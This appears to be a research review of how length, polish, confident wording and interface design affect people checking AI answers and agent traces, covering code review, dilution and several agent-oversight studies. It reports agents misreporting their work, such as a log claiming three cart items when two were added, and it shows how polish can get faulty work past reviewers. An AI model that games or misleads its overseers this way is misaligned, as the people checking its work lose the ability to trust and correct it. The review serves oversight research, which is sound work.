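For participants who had to explain themselves, irrelevant facts weakened the prediction almost as much as contradictory ones did. Their written thoughts suggest that trying hard led them to find meaning in facts that had none. One decided that a cheerful student was probably superficial and so would do worse. Another took occasional sport as a sign of energy and so of better grades. Their predictions became more extreme when the extra facts were supportive, so they weren't just being cautious.

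Nisbett and colleagues explained dilution by similarity. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles our picture of someone with poor grades, and a student who also plays tennis and keeps plants resembles it less. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, give evidence for a version of this explanation in which irrelevant details weaken or strengthen a prediction depending on how typical they are of the category. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues instead that people assume what they are told is relevant, as it usually is in conversation. The effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that this assumption applied. An overseer may make the same assumption about a report, but probably not about a raw log of tool calls.

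According to a third explanation, the extra material does no damage. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, a study with simple visual stimuli, attributes the effect to people overestimating the relevant evidence when they see it alone, so the error would lie in the judgment made without the irrelevant item.

There is also doubt about whether the original effect is real. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered version of the grade experiment that found no dilution among 796 participants, about five times as many as Tetlock and Boettger had. This result should count for more than the older ones on grades, which came from small groups. However, *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports the effect in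 a different task, judging faces. The effect was larger when the experimenters separated the top and bottom halves of each face to encourage people to combine the two deliberately.

### Why dilution is not reliance on a cue

Dilution differs from trust in a surface cue because it moves a judgment towards what the person would have assumed without the evidence, rather than towards what the cue suggests. It can weaken the effect of cues as well as substance. *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992) reports a study of voting in which irrelevant personal details about a candidate made people rely less on their attitude to the candidate's party.

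One simple explanation of dilution is that people average evidence when they should add it up. Suppose an overseer scores a serious fault at −10 and a polished summary at +5, and rejects any transcript with a negative average. The average is −2.5, with the fault contributing −5 and the polish +2.5. Adding four irrelevant steps, each scored at zero, brings the average to −0.83, with the fault contributing −1.67 and the polish +0.83. Both have lost two-thirds of their influence, so b and c in the earlier model have shrunk by the same proportion and their ratio is unchanged.

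But if the extra steps are also polished and the overseer gives each of them +5, the average is +2.5 and the overseer accepts the faulty work. No single piece of polish has more influence than before, but there are more pieces and still only one fault. Dilution and surface cues could therefore combine in long transcripts, although none of these experiments tested this.

### Auditors and lenders

Auditors routinely read long, mixed material and know that much of it will not matter. Even so, Hackenbrack showed in 1992 that irrelevant evidence made their assessments of fraud risk less extreme. Glover found the same kind of dilution among auditors in 1997. Having to justify the judgment made no clear difference in Glover's study, which conflicts with Tetlock and Boettger's result. Time pressure reduced the dilution, presumably because hurried auditors skipped some of the irrelevant items. Haste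 therefore does not always make judgment more superficial, although this benefit depends on the reader being able to tell what is irrelevant.

The amount of relevant information has weaker effects. Casey (1980) asked bank loan officers to predict which companies would go bankrupt. Those who received financial ratios, full statements and notes took longer than those without the notes but were no more accurate. This looks more like a plateau than an inverted U. Chewning and Harrell (1990) looked at individuals instead of averages in a similar task on financial distress. As the number of available cues grew (in this literature, a cue is any item of information, including a sound one such as a debt ratio), some people began to use fewer of them, and their judgments were less consistent. An average can therefore hide overload that affects only some people.

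### Code review and the size of a change

Code review is the closest match to overseeing coding agents. A developer reads a colleague's proposed change, looks for defects and decides whether to accept it.

The most familiar advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco by Smart Bear, a company that sells code-review software. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines by 50 developers over ten months, all done with the company's own tool. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, defects found per line dropped sharply in changes of more than 200 lines. A commentary by Conley adds that reviews became much less effective after about an hour, and that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects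 per line than average in 87% of cases.

The vendor's interest and the measure, defects found per line, are both reasons for caution. Nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. If reviewers find two defects in a 100-line change and two in a 1,000-line change, density falls by 90%, but the longer change may have had fewer defects per line. The AgileConnection article also refers readers to a book by the company for the statistical methods and controls.

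Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), avoided this problem by planting defects. Fifty developers, most of them professionals, reviewed one small change and then two large ones to the code of a text editor that few of them knew.

| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Mean number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
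| Small | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% |

The defects in the large changes might just have been harder to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared defects of a single type, in which the programmer had passed two arguments to a function in the wrong order. Of the 25 developers who reviewed change A right after the small change, 19 had caught the swap in the small change, but only 9 caught the first swap in change A and 8 caught the second.

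Everyone did the small review first, so tiredness could be part of the explanation. Developers found fewer defects overall in their second large review than in their first, and spent about 21 minutes on it rather than 30. But those who left change A until last caught its swaps about as often as those who did it earlier (10 and 8 of 25), which suggests that tiredness was not the main reason developers missed this defect. Time per line may matter more. Developers spent around 16 seconds per line on the small change and 3 on change A. Many participants also gave up during the large reviews, so the 50 who finished were probably more patient than most.

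Baum and colleagues measured the working memory of 45 of the developers by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores found more "delocalized" defects, which a reviewer can spot only by combining information from several places (a rank correlation of 0.24). For defects visible in one place, the correlation was almost zero, so working memory seems to matter mainly for the delocalized ones. However, the large changes were both longer and more complex, and Baum and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of length and complexity.

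They also did not analyse false alarms. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* did, in an experiment with 28 developers who reviewed either one large change or the same work split into coherent parts. Developers who reviewed the split version found about as many defects but raised fewer false alarms, so in signal-detection terms their sensitivity was higher.

### The position of a file

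Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically. In an earlier study that Bacchelli (2022) summarises, reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test.

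Fewer comments on later files could mean that those files contain fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 106 participants a code change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two defects for about half the participants. One defect was a condition that left out one case. Of the 56 people who had it in the first file, 34 (61%) found it, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who had it in the last. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which 52% found in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both differences are in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to tell whether position mattered more for one defect than for the other.

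Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of participants said a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. The whole change was only about 250 lines long, so reviewers' attention can become uneven even on material much shorter than an agent's transcript.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 code changes that touched at least two files. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. The effect on quality was much smaller. Among files that developers later changed again, 56.7% of those in first position were next changed as part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

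This is a crude measure of missed defects, because it counts a file as faulty whenever its next change includes a bug fix, which is true of more than half of all the files. Oddly, the rate was lowest for changes of ten files, at 35%, and around 60% for both very small and very large changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The data also cannot rule out that developers make many small changes to files that are already troublesome.

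### Missed evidence or a shift towards cues

The code review results concern missed evidence, and those studies did not vary how polished or confident the code looked. Neither they nor the dilution experiments show whether people give surface cues more weight as the material gets longer.

A few results bear more directly on surface cues. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) studied the order in which GitHub reviewers comment on files. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, 44.6% of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often starting instead with the largest edits or with files related to the author's description of the change. The description can therefore influence what a reviewer reads first, even if it has no direct effect on the verdict. If it leaves out the file with the fault, the reviewer may reach that file late or not at all.

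Brand names are the nearest equivalent of a surface cue in consumer research. In later experiments, Jacoby and colleagues found that shoppers who looked up product facts one at a time consulted the brand name especially often. A brand name can stand in for many separate facts, which makes it attractive to someone with too much to read. But to show that shoppers rely more on the name when they have more information, an experiment has to vary the amount of information and measure how much the name affects their choices.

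In an experiment for *Choice or information overload?*, Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux (2016) varied the number of options and the amount of information separately, and measured overload by how often people chose familiar products over unfamiliar ones. If people chose familiar products more often when given more options or information, that would be a change in what they rely on, not just a loss of accuracy. The change could also be reasonable, because having used a product before is real evidence about it, unlike an agent's confident tone.

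## Experiments with people judging AI answers

In many more recent experiments, participants judge an AI system's answer to a single question. They see the answer, often with an explanation, and then accept it, reject it or estimate how likely it is to be right. When someone accepts a wrong answer (false acceptance), researchers in this field call it over-reliance. The answers are rarely longer than a few paragraphs, so they are poor models of a two-thousand-step transcript. But experimenters can control the wording and difficulty of a short answer much more closely than those of a long transcript.

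### Longer explanations and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes, and the answers came from the now-old models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were.

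People could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1. People's ratings scored about 0.6, while the probabilities the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

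In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the model write nine versions of each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 9 words without an explanation, 24 to 34 words with a short one and 64 to 115 with a long one, depending on the model. Each question appeared in all nine versions across participants, so the confidence the model expressed was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

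People rated answers higher when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. The evidence for both effects is strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was over 100 for each step up in confident wording, 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against none. But the extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference.

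Longer explanations made people more inclined to accept the model's answers but left their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, about the same. Sensitivity could hardly have fallen, however, because most participants lacked the expertise to judge the exam questions. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to length when they could not judge even a short answer. The results may not apply to overseers who can judge a short answer but lose track of a long one.

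The nine versions cross a surface cue (confident wording) with length, which none of the other experiments below does. In principle, they could show whether tone matters more when there is more to read, but the main article reports the two effects separately and does not test this. The data are public, so someone could run the test, but the result would be hard to interpret. In the nine-word versions, people had only the model's stated confidence to go on, so it might have had a large effect for that reason alone. The long, hesitant explanations also contained extra hedges, such as a remark that further research might be needed, so the amount of hedging increased with length. Even the long explanations took less than a minute to read.

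Tone can be a useful cue. Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at the ratings people gave when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, which simulates a system that sounds sure only when that confidence is high. People's ratings then tracked correctness better. Tone is more likely to mislead people when a system sounds sure whatever its internal confidence. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may encourage this, because people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

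Assertive wording also affects people asked to find errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that differed in assertiveness or complexity, and asked crowdworkers to mark specific kinds of error. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Marking errors is closer to an overseer's task than estimating a probability is, and the result suggests that a checklist of faults does not remove the influence of tone.

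### Persuasive style and references

A generally persuasive style may affect people less than a model's direct claim to be reliable, such as "I am sure." *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with similar lengths across styles.

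People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = .03). Persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme version, which people also took longest to respond to. Accuracy did not differ reliably between conditions. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that as explanations became more persuasive, reliance would keep rising and accuracy would fall.

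That result is a little odd, because the AI was right about 70% of the time. If people had followed its correct and incorrect predictions more often by the same amount, their accuracy should have improved. For accuracy to stay level, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise about 2.3 times as much as reliance on correct ones. An exploratory analysis suggests something like this happened, since much of the additional reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. If it replicates, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions and worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

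An explanation might also raise trust just by being there. One way to test this is to show people an explanation that belongs to a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on two language models instead of people. The models judged how far off a forecast of electricity use was. They were right 45% of the time with no explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with a mismatched one. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The increase in confidence was statistically significant for the real explanation and just short of significance for the mismatched one (p = .051). These results aren't evidence about people, but the same control would be easy to add to an experiment with human participants.

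References can also make an answer look well supported. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three raters assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The raters often gave credit for length and for the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. When asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist, Gemini correctly said so but then listed changes based on other documents, and none of the raters objected. The raters were inconsistent, though, and sometimes marked down answers with sound references.

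Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the raters relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Their study could not test this claim and is best read as a set of examples. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the questions and rating form changed from round to round. The later rounds also had fewer questions, and the last used a simpler form, so the raters' workload may well have fallen.

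### Explanations and source passages

An overseer can read either an AI's account of the evidence or the evidence itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an experiment from the GPT-3.5 era. Eighty people judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims were hard to check because they came from a game in which players tried to fool each other. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

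The last two columns of the table show sensitivity (d′) and criterion (k), calculated from the average results. A participant's verdict counts as a rejection if it differed from the one in ChatGPT's explanation, whether or not the participant had seen that explanation.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
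| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. The explanation and the passages differed mainly in their effect on the criterion, since people who read the explanation were much more inclined to side with ChatGPT. Showing arguments for both sides reduced false acceptance from 65% to 44%, but it did so by making people less willing to agree with ChatGPT. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, and they were wrong more often when ChatGPT was right. Each condition had only 16 people, so small differences in d′ mean little.

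People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 1.0 minute for people who had only the explanation. They evidently read at least some of the passages, which came to around 1,900 words per claim. Even so, Si and colleagues found that they were not significantly more accurate than people with only the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages.

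This result is compatible with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence, even though the longest reading material did not produce the most agreement here. A longer explanation adds text from the system being judged, whereas additional passages give people something to check the answer against. Longer commentary and longer tool results in an agent's transcript may therefore have opposite effects.

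The experiment did not vary how fluent the explanations were, so it cannot show what made them persuasive. Participants often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic or that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. Those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one explanation labeled a claim false but then gave facts that supported it. A reader can catch this kind of error without outside evidence, but a more capable model may make it less often.

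### When checking costs too much

People may accept wrong answers because checking them is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a cost-benefit account. People weigh the effort of doing a task or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it, though not necessarily consciously, on this account. Explanations had seldom reduced over-reliance in earlier studies, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

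They state the account in words, but a simple version says that checking pays when

$$p\,q\,V > K$$

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, V is the value of catching it and K is the cost of checking. A longer transcript raises K and may lower q. Unless p or V rises enough to compensate, the overseer has less reason to check.

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. The mazes were on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50. In the first study, with 340 people, half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

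People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted wrong answers more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

They then varied how much effort it took to use the explanation. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than highlighting the path, and about as much as no explanation at all. In an exploratory study, the highlighted path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In a study with 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answers perfectly earns a person at most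 an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

These results support the claim that overseers miss more errors as checking gets harder. They don't separate the effect of length from that of complexity, because a larger maze has both longer paths and more wrong turns. They also don't show whether overseers rely on surface cues, because a highlighted path exposes the error instead of distracting from it. The account predicts when people stop checking, but not whether they then accept everything or judge by appearances.

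Surface cues could still fit this account by changing people's estimate of p, the chance of an error. Suppose catching an error is worth $100 and checking always works. If a reader thinks a plain report has a 20% chance of an error and a polished one has a 10% chance, checking is worth up to $20 of their time for the plain report and $10 for the polished one. The reader would check both if checking cost $5 and neither if it cost $30, so polish changes the decision only when checking costs between $10 and $20. If longer transcripts take more time to check, the weight people give surface cues would rise with length and then fall, and an experiment that compared only very short and very long transcripts could miss the effect. The maze studies did not test this prediction.

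### Time pressure and competing tasks

A deadline makes checking harder without changing the material. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and made some forms more useful relative to others. People who tended to over-rely on the AI used it differently from those who did not.

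Using AI under time pressure can be sensible. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision about a civic issue, based on documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness. People who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when the limit was 10 minutes, but worse essays when it was 30.

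The study measured the quality of people's own essays, not whether they accepted faulty answers, but two of its other results may matter for oversight. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the model from the start remembered the source documents less well. The extra 20 minutes also did little to improve their essays, but it substantially helped people who had begun on their own. If reviewing works the same way, giving overseers more time may not help much when they begin with the AI's summary.

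None of these experiments gave people a second task to occupy their attention, as Gilbert and colleagues did with tones and digits, but older research on automation did. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people supervised an automated monitoring system in a flight simulation. They missed many of the system's failures if it had been consistently reliable and they had other tasks to do at the same time, but they caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Competing tasks can therefore lead people to miss faults, but the experiment had no equivalent of a polished or confident report.

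Extra mental effort does not always make people accept more AI answers. The effect seems to depend on whether the effort goes into checking the advice or using it. In the maze studies, written directions were tedious to follow, yet people who received them accepted no more wrong answers than people who received a bare suggestion. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the most persuasive explanations slowed people down, but people followed the AI no more often than they did with neutral explanations. The cost-benefit account allows for this, because someone who finds advice laborious may ignore it and do the task alone. Overseers seldom have that option with a long agent run, which they can approve with one click but would need hours or days to redo.

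### Cognitive forcing

Some designers deliberately make advice harder to use by adding cognitive forcing functions, such as a checklist or a mandatory pause, which interrupt a quick decision and push people to think it through. The idea draws on dual-process theories, and doctors have used such methods to reduce errors in diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing conditions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. In the forcing conditions, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or make their own decision first. In the comparison conditions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately,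 sometimes with the AI's level of confidence.

| When the AI's suggestion was wrong | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the full decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on the full decision | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose the ingredient, but the reduction for the full decision could be due to chance. People in the forcing conditions still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

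Forcing also did not improve performance overall. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. Some of the protection against bad advice probably came from people using good advice less. That trade may well be worthwhile when overseeing an agent that works on a payments system, where a missed fault is costly.

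People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people tended to do worst with the systems they trusted and preferred most, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a review interface works.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Among those who scored low, the increase from 3% to about 6% was not significant, although they got better at picking the right ingredient.

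The three designs would not work equally well for overseeing agents. People can easily make their own decision first when judging a photograph of a meal, but for a three-hour database migration they would have to do much of the work themselves. A developer could instead write down what the agent should and should not change before opening its report. Delaying the report, or hiding it until the developer asks for it, would be simple to implement but would help only if the developer used the time to look at the underlying changes.

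## Experiments with people checking agent traces

Few experiments have asked people to accept or reject work that an agent did in many steps, as the developer with the finished database migration must. None of those described here varied both the length of a trace and its polish, so they don't show whether polish matters more when there is more to read. The tasks were also small. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose interviewees also mostly delegated small tasks, list the oversight of longer and more complex runs as future work. But the experiments give a fairly detailed picture of how people miss errors and how sure they feel afterwards.

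### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace lists the planned steps and describes each action, with summaries, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

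In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

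The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three and the participant believed it.

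Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had a similar complaint, and several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it. Many of the Magentic-UI users looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. That saves time but misses errors that aren't visible in the answer, such as an estimated ticket price that looks much like a real one.

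One participant did notice that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway. The study had no shorter trace for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the errors people would have caught with less to read.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize a trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The requirements checklist showed whether the agent had met each condition of the task, then listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace stayed available next to each summary.

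Participants looked at finished runs and said whether the output was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "impossible to confirm" as a right answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Judged wrong outputs correctly | Judged correct outputs correctly | Mean time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
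| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist's apparent advantage may come from easier errors, because the tasks were not balanced across displays. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .14). People using the checklist also took the longest and went back to the original trace most often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have found more errors because they spent more time in the trace.

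In signal-detection terms, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 with the flowchart and 1.0 with the citations, and the criterion (k) was 0.83 and 0.46, respectively. By these figures, people could tell good work from bad about equally well with either display but were more willing to approve work with the flowchart. However, the false-alarm rates behind this calculation are very rough because only one task per display had a correct output.

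Participants also explained their verdicts. Six accepted a wrong output because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". Another found it logical that the agent started with the website and its directory of people. Four pointed to the presence of evidence, including one who accepted a wrong output because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

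An agent's process can provide real evidence about its answer as well as surface cues. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, and the flowchart showed the plan more prominently than the execution. People who correctly accepted good outputs also often cited a reasonable process. To measure how much a reasonable-looking process sways the verdict, an experiment would have to pair the same wrong answer with both reasonable-looking and odd-looking processes. The reasons people write down after a decision may also differ from the ones that led them to it.

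Participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking ranked the full trace first.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study compared the interfaces more carefully. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace and four with a new interface. In each set of four, two outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks paired with each, and set a soft limit of five minutes per task. Participants could use the web freely.

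The new interface kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers made these annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, that requirement still got a green check mark.

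Hedges' g in the table is the difference between the interfaces in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
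| Confidence when people accepted a correct output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they rejected none of the correct outputs, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying, although it rests on only 11 missed errors per interface. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a correct one. This gap disappeared with the new interface. A team that sent its least confident approvals to a second reviewer would probably catch some errors with the ordinary trace but few with the new interface.

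Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have helped raise people's confidence. If so, they were a surface cue that did this without making people accept more wrong outputs. But the new interface also added links, highlights and a summary, and the study cannot separate their effects. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have made accuracy more similar between the interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks.

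### Checks that cannot reveal the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did before they handed off an agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

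Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

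The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did something more but kept it generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one.
- In 5, a test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

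In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the evidence that would have shown the fault. The agent had written a single function each time, so the transcript's length did not hide the fault. Participants took passing checks as a sign that the code was correct, but the checks did not cover the requirement the code violated.

Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. About 91% made some additional check in both rounds, so the increase seems to have come from better checks rather than more checks. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The rates depend heavily on the defects chosen, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

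A single success may be enough to undo most of the caution that a visible failure produces. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after one where the agent's code visibly failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent while it works, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. They had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether people corrected those actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer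 problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in stopping the ones that still occurred. Participants' accounts suggest that they stepped in when they could tell their judgment was needed, and that having the controls was not enough.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

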